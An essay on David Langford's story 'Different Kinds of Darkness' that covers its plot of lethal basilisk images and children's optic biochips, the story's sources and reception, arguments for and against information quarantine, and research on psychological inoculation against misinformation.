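# David Langford's "Different Kinds of Darkness" and information quarantine

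## The story, the idea behind it and the 2004 collection

"Different Kinds of Darkness" is a short story by the British science fiction writer David Langford. The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction published it in January 2000, and it won the 2001 Hugo Award for Best Short Story, which members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote on. It is set in a near future where certain pictures kill anyone who looks at them. Langford calls such a picture a basilisk, after the mythical reptile with a deadly gaze, or a BLIT, after the fictional Berryman Logical Imaging Technique that produces it. To keep children safe, adults have implanted a biochip in each child's optic nerves that blacks out the places where a basilisk might be, but nobody has told the children. This is an information quarantine, an arrangement that protects people from dangerous information by controlling what they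 can perceive or learn, though the phrase is not Langford's. The plot follows some schoolchildren who work out that they live inside one while daring each other to stare at a milder picture of the same kind. The full text is online in Lightspeed's reprint of *Different Kinds of Darkness*.

### Plot

Jonathan, the boy from whose viewpoint the story is told, always sees darkness outside the windows at home, at school and on the school bus. He knows two kinds of dark. In the ordinary kind, you can often see a little, and a torch helps. In the second kind, a torch lights nothing and even its beam is invisible. A friend who walks out of the school door seems to step into a solid black wall, but when Jonathan follows he finds only air. The same blackness blocks the view in parts of the school's corridors where pupils aren't supposed to go. Parents and teachers mutter something about "Deep Green"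 terrorists.

Beyond one of these black corridors is a storeroom, where Jonathan meets Khalid, Julie and Gary as the Shudder Club. Khalid once found a picture that someone had left in the school photocopier, a swirling black-and-white abstract that makes whoever stares at it sweat, shake and come close to fainting. The club exists to stare at it. Each member holds out for as long as possible while Gary keeps the time, a new candidate must last five seconds, and Khalid closes the meeting with a line he has picked up somewhere: "That which does not kill us, makes us stronger." (It is Nietzsche's, which nobody in the club seems to know.)

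In a maths lesson, the children learn, or nearly learn, what they have been playing with. Harry Steen, a chess and wargames enthusiast whom the club is considering admitting, distracts the elderly Mr Whitcutt from trigonometry by asking about terrorists and "blits". Whitcutt explains that the mathematicians Gödel and Turing showed that mathematics is booby-trapped, so every computer has problems that will crash it. At the end of the twentieth century, Vernon Berryman wondered whether a problem could crash the human brain. He found one and devised a way to put it into an image, which killed him. Terrorists now need only a photocopier or a stencil to spread such images. One broke into a BBC studio and showed the live cameras the Parrot, the best-known lethal basilisk, which is shaped like a perched bird, and millions of viewers died. Jonathan asks whether the special dark outdoors is there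 to stop people seeing such things. Whitcutt more or less admits it and says that pupils hear the rest when they are older. When Khalid then asks, too casually, whether some BLITs give only a slight jolt, Whitcutt gives him a long look and resumes the lesson.

The club has been investigating the second kind of darkness. Khalid has learned, by getting caught, that it hides a child from other children but not from teachers. Jonathan has noticed that the bus driver appears to watch the road through a windscreen that looks black to the passengers. Both observations could have other explanations. The teachers might carry some sort of detector, and Gary suggests that a computer steers the bus while the driver pretends. Julie's mirror experiment is much harder to explain away. Standing outside a dark zone, she held a mirror just inside it, so that the darkness seemed to cut off her arm, and shone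 a torch at where she knew the mirror was. She could not see the mirror, but the beam came back out and made a bright patch on her clothes or the wall.

If the darkness were a substance or a field that absorbed light, no patch should have appeared, because the torchlight had to cross it twice, on the way in and on the way back. So light passes through this darkness, but the children can't see through it. Jonathan points out that they had been seeing the same thing in their classrooms every sunny day, when sunlight fell on the floor beneath windows that looked out on solid black. Since the teachers and the driver see perfectly well, the obvious place to look for the darkness is inside the children's heads. The club doesn't reach this idea. Its members note that the optics textbooks have nothing on the subject, and hope that Harry, who is good at physics, will think of new experiments.

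Harry never gets the chance, because at his first meeting he opens the ring binder that holds the picture, goes rigid, and falls sideways, bleeding from the mouth. Whitcutt, who has been suspicious since Khalid's question, walks in shading his eyes and orders Khalid to cover the picture. In her office, the Principal, Ms Fortmayne, tells the club that the picture is a BLIT known as the Trembler, which causes convulsions but does not normally kill. Some countries use large posters of it for riot control, and she shows it briefly, under medical supervision, to pupils about to leave school. Harry is a borderline epileptic and has had a fit.

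Whitcutt then remarks that he never got used to the idea of a school as a terrorist target, and Jonathan works out why theirs is one. The Deep Greens object to biochips and control systems, as Khalid had read in an old magazine. If they are attacking a school, the biochips must be in the pupils and must be creating the darkness that adults can see through. Ms Fortmayne concedes all of this, adding that the children's parents agreed to the implants and that pupils take control of their own when they leave. Khalid objects that the school also blacks out indoor corridors just to keep pupils out of them. She does not answer him or punish anyone.

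At the end of the school day, the caretaker unlocks a side door with a crowd of pupils behind him. The door swings inward, bringing in from the dark a sheet of paper that somebody has pinned to the outside. The caretaker glances at it and drops dead. Jonathan grabs the sheet and crumples it, but he has already seen the image on it, the Parrot.

Jonathan wakes in the school sickroom. Whitcutt tells him that nobody expected him to live, and credits his survival to practice with the Trembler, a sort of vaccination that no adult had thought of or would have dared to try. The authorities are going to reassess the whole biochip programme. Whitcutt and Ms Fortmayne also have a present for him. A radio signal has already changed the settings of his biochips. Jonathan looks to the window, expecting black, and sees roofs and chimney pots under a red sunset, the first he has seen except on video. The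 rest of the club has sent a slightly bent bar of chocolate and a card with the motto on it.

### Where the idea came from

Langford had been writing about basilisks for more than a decade by then. The first story, "Blit", appeared in the British magazine Interzone in 1988. Langford told Andrew Liptak in *Author Spotlight* that it began with Douglas Hofstadter's favourite analogy for Gödel's theorem, in the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The analogy is a record that no one can play because its vibrations destroy the record player. It made Langford wonder about images that would do the same to human vision.

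In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a machine can check a system's proofs, and the system proves only true statements, then the system cannot prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic. He constructed, inside the system, a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove it, which makes the statement true. In Hofstadter's version the record player stands for the system and the record for the statement. A crude player is unharmed because it cannot reproduce the sounds on the record. A player good enough to reproduce any sound will also reproduce the one that shakes it to pieces, so there is always a record it cannot play.

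The idea also drew on computer vision. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, an essay on the website of his newsletter Ansible, Langford recalls reading a good deal about the failings of pattern-recognition software. The human brain also does an enormous amount of pattern recognition, because the image on the retina is rather poor. Perhaps, then, a picture could be a Trojan horse that the visual system accepts like any other input and that brings the whole system down. The two lines of thought, he writes, "came together in a blaze of implausibility". In a scientific report he invented for "Blit", Langford calls the result "Gödelian shock input", meaning data that the brain cannot fit into its own way of representing things.

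Earlier writers had used similar ideas. Langford's signed entry *Basilisks* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists scientists who die of too much alien knowledge in Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957) and an interstellar broadcast that destroys clever minds in Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969). The closest precedent is Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), in which a riddle puts everyone who identifies it into a coma. Cherniak tentatively calls the riddle "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine", and Hofstadter co-edited the 1981 anthology that included the story.

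Gödel's theorem does not imply that any such image exists. An unprovable statement does no damage to the system that cannot prove it, and every other proof still stands. The destruction of the record player has no counterpart in the mathematics. Turing's result, which Whitcutt also invokes, is that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. That is a limit on prediction, and a computer caught in an endless calculation can be interrupted without harm. To get from these results to the Parrot, one would have to assume that human vision is a formal system of the relevant kind, that its troublesome input would fit on a sheet of paper, and that failing to process it would kill the viewer rather than puzzle him. The last assumption in particular has no support in logic, and students read Gödel's sentence every year without harm. Whitcutt hedges his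 version as "one way of looking at it", and Langford's essay ends with the hope that BLITs are impossible.

The real term for the broader worry is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The Parrot fits this definition awkwardly because it contains no claim that could be true. It harms people through its effect on the eye and brain. Berryman's technique fits much better, because it is correct knowledge of how to make such images and lets anyone who has it kill strangers with a stencil.

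According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross openly acknowledged borrowing the basilisk. Egan used it in a 1994 novel and MacLeod in a 1998 novel, both of which predate "Different Kinds of Darkness". The encyclopedia's entry *Wixey, Matt* (2025) says that Matt Wixey's novel *Basilisk* (2025) puts a basilisk at the heart of a videogame, still undiscovered but evidently already deadly.

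### Publication and awards

Hugo voters in 2001 knew Langford for his fan writing rather than his fiction. He had won Best Fan Writer, the award for amateur writing about the field, twelve years running. The short story nomination was his first for fiction, and in *Fame At Last* (2001), a column he wrote when the shortlist came out, he says he needed to lie down for a bit. According to the Hugo Awards, the other finalists were "Kaddish for the Last Survivor" by Michael A. Burstein, "Moon Dogs" by Michael Swanwick, "The Elephants on Neptune" by Mike Resnick and "The Gravity Mine" by Stephen Baxter.

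The convention announced the results in Philadelphia on Sunday 2 September 2001. Langford won Short Story and, yet again, Fan Writer. *Hugo Awards Winners* (Locus, 2001) records that the editor David G. Hartwell accepted the Short Story award for him. Hartwell also chose the story for *Year's Best SF 6* (2001) and, with Kathryn Cramer, for *The Hard SF Renaissance* (2002). The Science Fiction Awards Database's page on *David Langford* also lists two unsuccessful nominations, for the HOMer Award in 2001 and for the translated short story category of Japan's Seiun Awards for science fiction in 2003.

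### The collection and its reviewers

The book *Different Kinds of Darkness* came out in January 2004 from Cosmos Books, an American imprint. It collects 36 of Langford's "straight" stories, from his first professional sale in 1975 to a piece from 2003. His parodies had appeared in a companion volume in 2003. Langford's web page for the book groups the stories as nineteen science fiction, four fantasy, nine horror and, at the end, the four about basilisks. The 2015 ebook adds six items, the latest from 2010, and runs to about 126,000 words according to File 770, a science fiction news site.

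The four basilisk stories appear in order of publication: "Blit"; "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), a prequel about the research behind the first basilisk; "comp.basilisk FAQ", which the science journal Nature printed in December 1999; and the title story. The protective measures vary from story to story. In "Blit", for instance, the terrorist wears distorting goggles while he sprays his stencil. The stories also differ in style. Nicholas Whyte, who posted a review under the name nwhyte, describes the four as a police procedural, a tale of academic politics, an internet document and a schoolboy yarn. He calls the sequence the "crowning glory" of the book, whose fantasies he found formulaic.

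Elsewhere in the collection, Langford writes more than once about people being tricked by an institution. In "Cube Root", which won a British award in 1986, soldiers keep order after a nuclear strike until they discover that someone faked the disaster and that they may be the subjects of a behavioural study. Publishers Weekly singled out that story in its review of *Different Kinds of Darkness* and found a "subversive wit" in even the most serious pieces. Gary Dalkin, in the British critical journal Vector (2004), thought that the book often satirised institutions and that Langford distrusts new technology chiefly because he knows how flawed people are.

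Most of the praise for the title story is easiest to find on Langford's own page, where he chose the extracts. Greg Beatty, in Strange Horizons, calls it "a perfect example of what a short science fiction story should be". James Reichert, in Tangent, admires its fresh idea and "an odd point of view that is just right", while Paul Di Filippo, in Asimov's, reports that writers from Bruce Sterling to Egan had hailed the four basilisk stories. The extracts also include one from a Romanian critic, Michael Haulica, who wondered whether the story was too short to develop its characters. Robert Killheffer (2002) was cooler in *Books*, which appeared in the magazine that first printed the story. He gave it one sentence, grouping it with several idea-driven stories that were "stimulating in their own ways" but did not all create as vivid a world as Ted Chiang's "Seventy-Two Letters".

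Langford quotes Dalkin's review at length but omits its verdict on the title story. Dalkin admired "Blit" as wry, enigmatic and unsettling, but thought the treatment had become "rather too cosy" by the fourth story, and considered the rest of the book, outside the basilisk sequence, "far superior". Dalkin objected to the title story's resemblance to Harry Potter. Langford acknowledges the resemblance in his afterword, where he says that a friend, Tanya Brown, insisted on calling the story "Harry Potter and the BLIT". Dalkin added that the story deserved its Hugo only if *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, that year's Best Novel, deserved one too.

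The complaint has some merit. The caretaker dies on the threshold, and his death gets little more than a "poor old George" before the chocolate arrives. But the school-story manner that Dalkin found cosy is also the point of view that Reichert found just right, and the puzzle depends on it because an adult narrator would have understood the dark immediately.

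## The school's case for shielding and the children's case for looking

Ms Fortmayne defends the implants in only a few sentences, spoken to children she has just caught. Her case is stronger than she makes it sound. Most of the support for it comes from the three earlier basilisk stories, in which Langford describes the threat and shows other kinds of protection failing.

### Why a warning is not enough

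The caretaker glances at a basilisk on a sheet of paper and is dead before he hits the ground, with no chance of treatment or of being more careful next time. Adults usually teach children to recognise dangers such as traffic or bleach, but a child would have to see a basilisk to recognise it. Willpower doesn't help either because, according to *comp.basilisk FAQ*, the optic nerves accept the image involuntarily. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes a similar trap in Cherniak's riddle, which nobody can separate from the surrounding data without falling victim to it.

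A warning helps when somebody already knows where the picture is, as when Whitcutt shades his eyes in the storeroom and tells Khalid to shut his own. But terrorists put up their images at night and without notice, so the first person to find a new one may well die from seeing it.

"Blit" shows how little the law can do about this. A terrorist called Robbo sprays the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian district, and the police catch him at the door of a gay pub. Four officers die when they look at his stencil. The survivors can't charge him with murder, because the stencil is the only evidence and anyone who examined it would die. No law covers "brain hacking", so Robbo expects only a fine for graffiti.

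He doesn't live to pay it. While spraying, he wore "shatter-goggles", which break up the view like a kaleidoscope, but he has seen the broken-up Parrot many times. In his cell he begins, idly at first, to imagine the fragments and outlines. He tries to stop and begs the police for alcohol to cloud his memory, but they refuse. His brain puts the pieces together, and the picture kills him even though he has never properly seen it. If fragments can add up like this, a shield that only blurs or distorts the view is not safe in the long run. That would be a good reason for making the children's darkness total, though Langford never gives it.

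"What Happened at Cambridge IV" describes how an unhinged member of staff first leaked the images from a secret computing laboratory. The leaker is the narrator, the laboratory's deputy director, who is infatuated with Berryman and will do almost anything to protect his funding. One of the narrator's schemes, a faked act of sabotage, accidentally kills Berryman's colleague Ceri Turner while she is recording her own brain activity. Berryman builds on her recordings and finally produces an image that works, which kills him because the department couldn't afford protective glasses. The narrator decides to die by looking at it too, but first he posts disks of the image data to people on a security watchlist, hoping to start a terrorist movement.

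By the time of *comp.basilisk FAQ*, which Langford wrote as the help page of an online discussion group, governments are trying to stop the images from spreading. They have suppressed Berryman's original paper and classified almost everything about his death. Websites and email may carry only plain text, and displaying a picture requires a government licence, which is rarely granted. Many countries have a mandatory death penalty for posting image files to a newsgroup. The anonymous compilers miss television and the old, colourful web, but think the risks are too great.

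Jonathan's Britain is a little less strict than the FAQ's. He has seen sunsets on video, and his school has a photocopier, so we can't assume that all the FAQ's rules apply in his story. The adults there have shifted much of the protection from restricting the network to blocking what children see.

### An argument from outside the stories

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2006) defends related restrictions in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*. His examples include poisons, bombs and computer viruses, and he does not discuss Langford. He imagines someone finding a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke. Using it would be wrong whatever the aim, he argues, and spreading it would also be wrong unless there is an independent reason to do so. The only such reason he can see is the principle that information should be free, which is the principle in dispute. He admits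 that he has no argument to offer someone who ranks that principle above the lives at stake.

Little knowledge is as bad as that. Müller thinks it's easy to imagine a good use for almost anything, giving the example of poisoning Hitler. He therefore wants most kinds of dangerous knowledge restricted to a select few. Society needs doctors who understand poisons and technicians who understand bombs, but it must control how they use that knowledge.

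He also explains why ease of copying matters. He thinks nuclear weapons have stayed rare because the equipment and raw materials are hard to get. If people could download a bomb and copy it like software, some terrorist group would already have used one. Langford's basilisks can be copied that easily, since anyone who photocopies the Parrot has a second working weapon.

This supports the school in keeping the Parrot, and Berryman's technique, away from almost everyone. It gives much less support to hiding the implants, because learning about the biochip behind his eyes does not teach a pupil how to kill anyone. Müller is also wary of censorship meant to protect people from corrupting material. He would want certainty that the material does harm, and he calls even the case of minors doubtful, though he allows that they may need protection because they are not yet fully autonomous.

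The school can answer that wrongly exposing children is worse than wrongly shielding them, because a child who sees the Parrot dies. Pupils who are shielded unnecessarily lose something real when they miss years of looking out of the window, but the quarantine ends when they leave school, and they can start looking as young adults.

### How the shield works and how it fails

The biochip blocks the children's sight in particular places. Streets and the views from windows are black, but the school's high-walled playground is visible, presumably because the walls keep out anything a terrorist might put up. Because the chip doesn't have to recognize individual basilisks, it protects against a new design as well as it does against the Parrot, as long as the image is somewhere the adults expect danger. It also depends on adults who go without it, since somebody has to drive the bus that the children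 reach by feeling their way along a handrail, and the caretaker they wait behind has to see what he is doing.

The attack at the end of the story exploits the chips' dependence on place. While the side door is shut, its outer face belongs to the dark outdoors, and no pupil could see a sheet of paper pinned there. When the door swings inward, it carries the sheet into the building, where the chips let the children see. Langford doesn't say exactly where the boundary runs, but the sheet has evidently crossed it. A chip that recognised pictures might have blacked out the Parrot, the most famous basilisk, but would have missed a new one. Nobody in the story suggests blocking by both place and picture.

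The Trembler got past the shield without any attacker. Ms Fortmayne, in the text at Lightspeed, calls it "the information-war equivalent of a neutron bomb". When Khalid reminds her that somebody left it in the photocopier, she replies, "Mistakes do happen." The school shows the image to its leavers, so the club's picture was almost certainly the school's own copy, left in a part of the building that the chips treated as safe. The same objection applies to Müller's select few, since specialists who hold dangerous information can also leave it somewhere by mistake.

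The chips also can't stop children from thinking, because they edit sight but leave hearing, memory and conversation alone. Whitcutt answered questions about BLITs in class, the laboratory had old copies of New Scientist, and Jonathan had overheard his parents shouting about something that sounded like "biochip". After one more remark from Whitcutt, he worked out the secret. Ms Fortmayne evidently expected some pupil to do so eventually, since she says, "There had to be a first time." Jonathan's discovery hurts nobody, but it means that the secret lasts only until a bright child connects the clues.

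Suppressing the research has gone no better. In the FAQ, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California soon generated a second basilisk and MIT, "disastrously", a third. Langford gives no dates for these, so the other laboratories may have read Berryman's paper before it disappeared. Even if the paper had stayed secret, people could still have found basilisks in the Mandelbrot set, where the FAQ places two families of them. The set is a real mathematical object with a short definition. A complex number *c* belongs to it if the results stay within bounds forever when one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds *c*. The set's boundary shows new detail at every magnification, and the set is symmetrical about a horizontal line, which is presumably why Langford's two families sit at symmetrical positions. The FAQ withholds those positions. That may delay people, but anyone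 with a computer can search for them, and in "Blit" a popular magazine has already encouraged its readers to generate a different fractal at home, with catastrophic results.

Because of all this leakage, the school thinks each child's eyes need protecting, while the children doubt that any barrier will hold.

### What the children could say for themselves

The Shudder Club never sets out a case for looking. When Ms Fortmayne says that pupils may choose whether to take risks once they are old enough, Jonathan guesses that all five are thinking something like "we took our risks with the Trembler and got away with it". This is bravado, and Harry, who bit his tongue in a fit, might not agree that he got away with it. Even so, the children have the basis for a serious argument.

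The adults have misjudged what children can bear. The school allows its leavers to look at the Trembler for two seconds, but Khalid, who is younger, can look at it for twenty. This does not show how well he would withstand a lethal image. Still, the school set its limits without ever trying to find out how much children could bear.

The children also have a claim to know what adults have done to their eyes. On the way back to class, Jonathan cringes at the thought that the same chip, programmed differently, could make him blind to everything, everywhere. His fear is reasonable, because he can see the sunset at the end of the story only because somebody sent a radio signal, and another signal could presumably block the view again. People have good reason to want to know that others control their sight, even if those others are kind. A child who thinks the darkness is part of the world also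 can't tell a faulty chip from a dark street, and wouldn't think to report the fault.

The shield can also fail. The pupils who jostle behind the caretaker have never been taught to look down before opening a door, or to leave unfamiliar sheets of paper to an adult. They have spent their lives relying on a protection they don't know they have, so they are unprepared when it lets the Parrot through. An adult on a street in the same city at least knows there is something to fear.

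The Trembler supports this point less clearly than it first seems to. If Khalid had known what BLITs were when he opened the photocopier, he might have handed the picture in. But the club half knew by the time it invited Harry. After Whitcutt's lesson, Julie joked that they were terrorists and ought to give themselves up, and Gary replied that their picture was different because it didn't kill people. They even wondered whether Harry's mathematical brain would help him hold out or make the picture hit him harder, and enjoyed arguing it both ways. When Gary later objects that the biochips are "doing experiments on people", he has a point, but he and his friends had just done one on Harry. They didn't know, however, that such a picture can bring on a fit in someone prone to epilepsy. The adults knew this and hadn't told them.

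Some members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, hold a view close to the children's. Members there have borrowed the word "basilisk" for ideas that may harm those who learn them. One commenter accepted that some material is dangerous and concluded that a programme for learning to handle it was "really not optional". Another argued that people need to inoculate themselves, because such ideas are natural enough that somebody reinvents them every so often, and silence leaves people vulnerable.

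A third commenter suggested preparing people for an idea if they are likely to run into it anyway, and containing it if it is obscure or if nothing can be done for those it harms. The Parrot meets the conditions for both policies. Terrorists stencil it on walls, so people may run into it at any time, and before Jonathan nobody was known to have survived it. We can't use this test to choose between the policies until someone establishes whether preparation works.

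These arguments carry over only so far. People can approach a disturbing idea gradually, discuss it with friends and hear replies to it, but they can't do any of this with a picture that kills at a glance. On the other hand, one of the same commenters observed that people can safely learn and think about Langford's basilisks, but not about an idea that harms those who understand it. Robbo's death shows that brooding on remembered fragments is dangerous, but Whitcutt talks about the Parrot to a whole class without harming anyone, so the school could have told its pupils a great deal without showing them anything.

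### The Deep Greens and a sceptic

The Deep Greens, who appear in the story only through what others say about them, want something different. They dislike control systems, and Khalid vaguely remembers that they also think biochips are unnatural, "or something". The objection that biochips are unnatural would apply even to an adult who chose an implant freely and could switch it off. The children don't object to the technology itself. They want to know about their chips and have a say in them, and Jonathan is delighted when somebody adjusts his.

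A person can hold the Deep Greens' opinion without sharing their methods. Jonathan is fairly sure he heard the word "unnatural" in his parents' quarrel, and after a moment's fright he decides they can't be mixed up with terrorists. Müller makes the same distinction in real politics. He would let Al Qaeda keep a website to defend its views, but not to publish instructions for making bombs. By that standard, the Deep Greens would be allowed to argue against implants in public but not to hand out stencils.

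The Deep Greens' murders don't support their argument against the chips. Parents accept the chips because people like the Deep Greens put basilisks where children might see them, and each attack gives parents another reason to do so. The best defence of the objection is that it doesn't depend on the people who kill for it. A system that can black out a street for safety can also black out anything else its operators choose, and Khalid, who has never hurt anyone on purpose, makes a similar complaint directly to Ms Fortmayne.

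A sceptic would say that all three parties are worrying about nothing, and that basilisks do harm only through the precautions people take against them. The heroine of Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) takes this view of what she calls the Langford hack. In the passage that Langford quotes in his Ansible essay, she dismisses the hack as "a viral meme in its own right". She thinks it has survived for centuries like an old joke, and that it wastes resources whenever anyone takes precautions on the slim chance that whatever somebody can imagine, somebody can also build.

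That objection is sound in the real world, and Langford says he hopes she is right. It fails in Jonathan's world, where the Parrot has killed millions of television viewers and, eventually, a school caretaker. Even there, part of it still applies. The deaths prove that basilisks exist, but they don't show how many are on the streets on an ordinary day, and Langford gives no figure. Blacking out every street and every window view for the whole of childhood is a very large precaution. To judge whether it is proportionate, the adults would need to know how often a child who could see would meet a basilisk.

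The school and the children agree that the Parrot kills, but they disagree about whether exposure to a weaker image protects anyone from a stronger one, and so about whether the club's members were training themselves or were just lucky. They also disagree about whether the shield had to be secret to work. It is also unclear who was entitled to agree to it, since the children who would wear it were too young to be asked. The chips that hide the streets also hide a few school corridors, so Khalid can fairly ask when protecting the pupils became controlling them.

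## Whether exposure could protect the children

Whitcutt believes that Jonathan survived the Parrot because he had practised on the Trembler. If so, the children have accidentally found a mental defence, and the school might one day let its pupils look out of the windows. But Jonathan is only one boy, and he differed from the dead caretaker in other ways besides practice.

### The club's results

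The Shudder Club wanted an ordeal and ended up with a sort of experiment, because Gary timed everyone. Six children look at the Trembler in the course of the story, and Lightspeed's text gives these details:

| Child | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Khalid | 18 seconds, later 20 | Hands and arms start to shake at about 17 seconds |
| Jonathan | 8 seconds, then 10, later between 10 and 11 | Nearly faints on first reaching 10 |
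| Julie | 10 seconds | Turns very white |
| Gary | 10 seconds | Sweats heavily |
| Heather | Just under 5 seconds, later at least 5 | Hand trembles violently after the failed attempt |
| Harry | None given | Goes rigid at once and has a seizure |

Ms Fortmayne doesn't say how the school-leavers react to their two seconds.

Six children are too few to establish a seizure rate. One seizure among six is 17%, but the exact 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that could reasonably have produced this result, runs from about 0.4% to 64%. At the lowest rate, a group of six would have at least one seizure only 2.5% of the time, and at the highest rate it would have one or none only 2.5% of the time. A school that tried the ordeal on a thousand pupils might therefore have anywhere from about four seizures to 640.

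The evidence about the Parrot is even weaker. If a child with Jonathan's training survives it with probability *p*, the chance of seeing one survival in one trial is also *p*, and the interval excludes only values of *p* below 2.5%. Jonathan's survival is therefore compatible with training that fails to save 97 children in every hundred. The caretaker's death alone is just as uninformative, since it is compatible with an untrained survival rate of up to 97.5%. If chance alone had determined which one of the two survived, it would have been Jonathan half the time.

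That sum leaves out the millions of people the Parrot killed in a single broadcast, which everyone in Jonathan's world knows about. Given those deaths, even one survivor is good evidence that something about the boy, or about the way he saw the picture, was unusual, though it doesn't show what.

### Other reasons he might have lived

Jonathan may have seen the Parrot more briefly or less clearly than the caretaker did. He was already grabbing and crumpling the sheet, and a crumpled Parrot may be less deadly than a flat one. But the caretaker only glanced at it, and Jonathan saw enough to remember twirly bits and patterns like fractals.

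The smaller child whom Jonathan shoved aside to reach the paper may also have seen the Parrot. This child was presumably standing nearer the door than he was and, as far as we know, had never seen the Trembler. Nobody in the story asks whether the child saw the Parrot, and Whitcutt mentions no death except the caretaker's. Perhaps the child was looking elsewhere, or couldn't see past a grown man. But if the child did see it, then somebody without any training survived it too, which would be evidence against Whitcutt's theory.

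Youth is another possible explanation, though it can hardly be enough by itself. Whitcutt speaks of "young, flexible minds", and the biochips have kept children away from basilisks, so the adults may have little recent experience of how children react. But an audience of millions must have included plenty of children, and nobody mentions that they were spared.

Jonathan may also have been unusually resistant from the start. The club's five-second entry test keeps out less resistant children, so such a child is more likely to be found among its members. The test also makes the line they recite, "We are the ones who can take it", true whether or not the ordeals have strengthened anybody.

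### What practice does seem to change

The club members' improvement over time is better evidence that exposure protects them than Jonathan's survival is. Whitcutt says that adult crowds fall down in convulsions once they have properly registered the Trembler, yet Khalid can stare at it for twenty seconds. Natural toughness might explain that, but it can't so easily explain why Jonathan, Khalid and Heather all beat their own earlier records.

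The first time Jonathan reached ten seconds he was about to faint or be sick, but a few weeks later he was "sailing beyond" ten. This suggests that the picture itself had come to affect him less, and that the children hadn't only become more stubborn, as people do when they learn to hold a hand in iced water. The comparison with adults is rough, because Whitcutt doesn't say how long the crowds looked, but it's reasonable to conclude that tolerance of the Trembler grows with practice, at least in children who can stand it to begin with.

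The club's motto claims much more. Nietzsche wrote "me", and the club's change to "us" makes the line easier to refute. Harry survived the Trembler, but it didn't make him stronger. The motto also leaves out anyone the ordeal kills, so it could be true of every survivor of a training scheme that killed most of its pupils. Anyone deciding whether to begin the training would also want to know how many it killed.

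One blogger who liked the story called it "just a touch naive" without saying why, though the happy ending makes the criticism understandable. Whitcutt's remarks are more cautious than the motto, since he speaks only of reassessing the biochip programme, not of training anyone else.

### Vaccinating people against arguments

Psychologists have used Whitcutt's comparison since the 1960s. William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the premise that people are most vulnerable on beliefs they have never heard disputed. They are confident in these beliefs but have no practice defending them, like somebody raised in a "germ-free environment". The pupils shielded by biochips are in much the same position.

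McGuire tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using health advice that hardly anyone questioned, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. He told them he was developing a test of analytical thinking. Each attack was an essay of about 600 words that made two arguments against the advice. Before some attacks, students read another essay that raised two objections to the advice and refuted them in detail. Afterwards they marked their agreement with the advice on a scale from 1 to 15.

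Agreement averaged 12.44 without any essays and 9.94 after the attack alone. When students first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack, agreement averaged 12.16. But when the attack used new arguments, it fell to 9.96, almost the same as with no refutation.

This result is awkward for Whitcutt because Jonathan's survival required protection to carry over from one picture to another. Jonathan had trained on the Trembler and then met the Parrot, which he recognised as belonging to "the same terrible family" although it looked completely different. McGuire's students showed no such carry-over when they had only the refutation.

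McGuire didn't think that settled the matter. Two earlier studies had found protection against new arguments when days passed between the defence and the attack, and he suspected that people need time to think of reasons for what they believe. When he added an essay giving reasons for the advice, agreement stayed at 11.25 against new arguments. Jonathan had weeks rather than minutes, but it's hard to see what reasons he could have thought of.

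The basic effect has held up fairly well. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, who read the attack two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among the inoculated students and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand. The benefit was clear for a statement about investing in education but too small to distinguish from chance for one about antibiotics.

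Most recent work tries to protect people from misinformation, often by teaching them the tricks behind it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested how long the protection lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A text about the scientific consensus on climate change had an effect of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. A game's effect started at 0.78 but was no longer statistically significant by the ninth day. A short video's effect started at about 0.30 and was still 0.23 after 29 days. Reading the text a second time raised its effect at 29 days to 0.48.

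These effects are useful, but they would be too weak for a vaccine against the Parrot. Maertens and colleagues warn that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, reports modest average short-term effects of 0.35 on how credible people find misleading material and 0.23 on their willingness to share it. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, the protection lasts at least a week, and three months or more with reminders.

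The story doesn't show how long any protection would last, because Jonathan apparently meets the Parrot on the same day as his last session with the Trembler. Its one detail about memory fits the research badly. In the experiments, protection lasted best in people who remembered the lesson, but the club's members always forget between meetings what the picture looks like, so any resistance they are developing doesn't come from remembering it.

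Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved their discrimination without making them more suspicious. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation made people more inclined to call things false but no better at telling the difference. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, leans towards the view that inoculation improves discrimination, but notes that all 33 experiments in the Simchon analysis came from one extended research group, so they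 may share a flaw.

A newer trial, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), falls somewhere in between. The researchers briefed American adults on common persuasion tactics and reminded them that a tactic doesn't prove a claim false. The gap between people's belief in true and false claims widened by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when the claims were unfamiliar, but did not widen significantly across all claims. People believed true claims as much as before.

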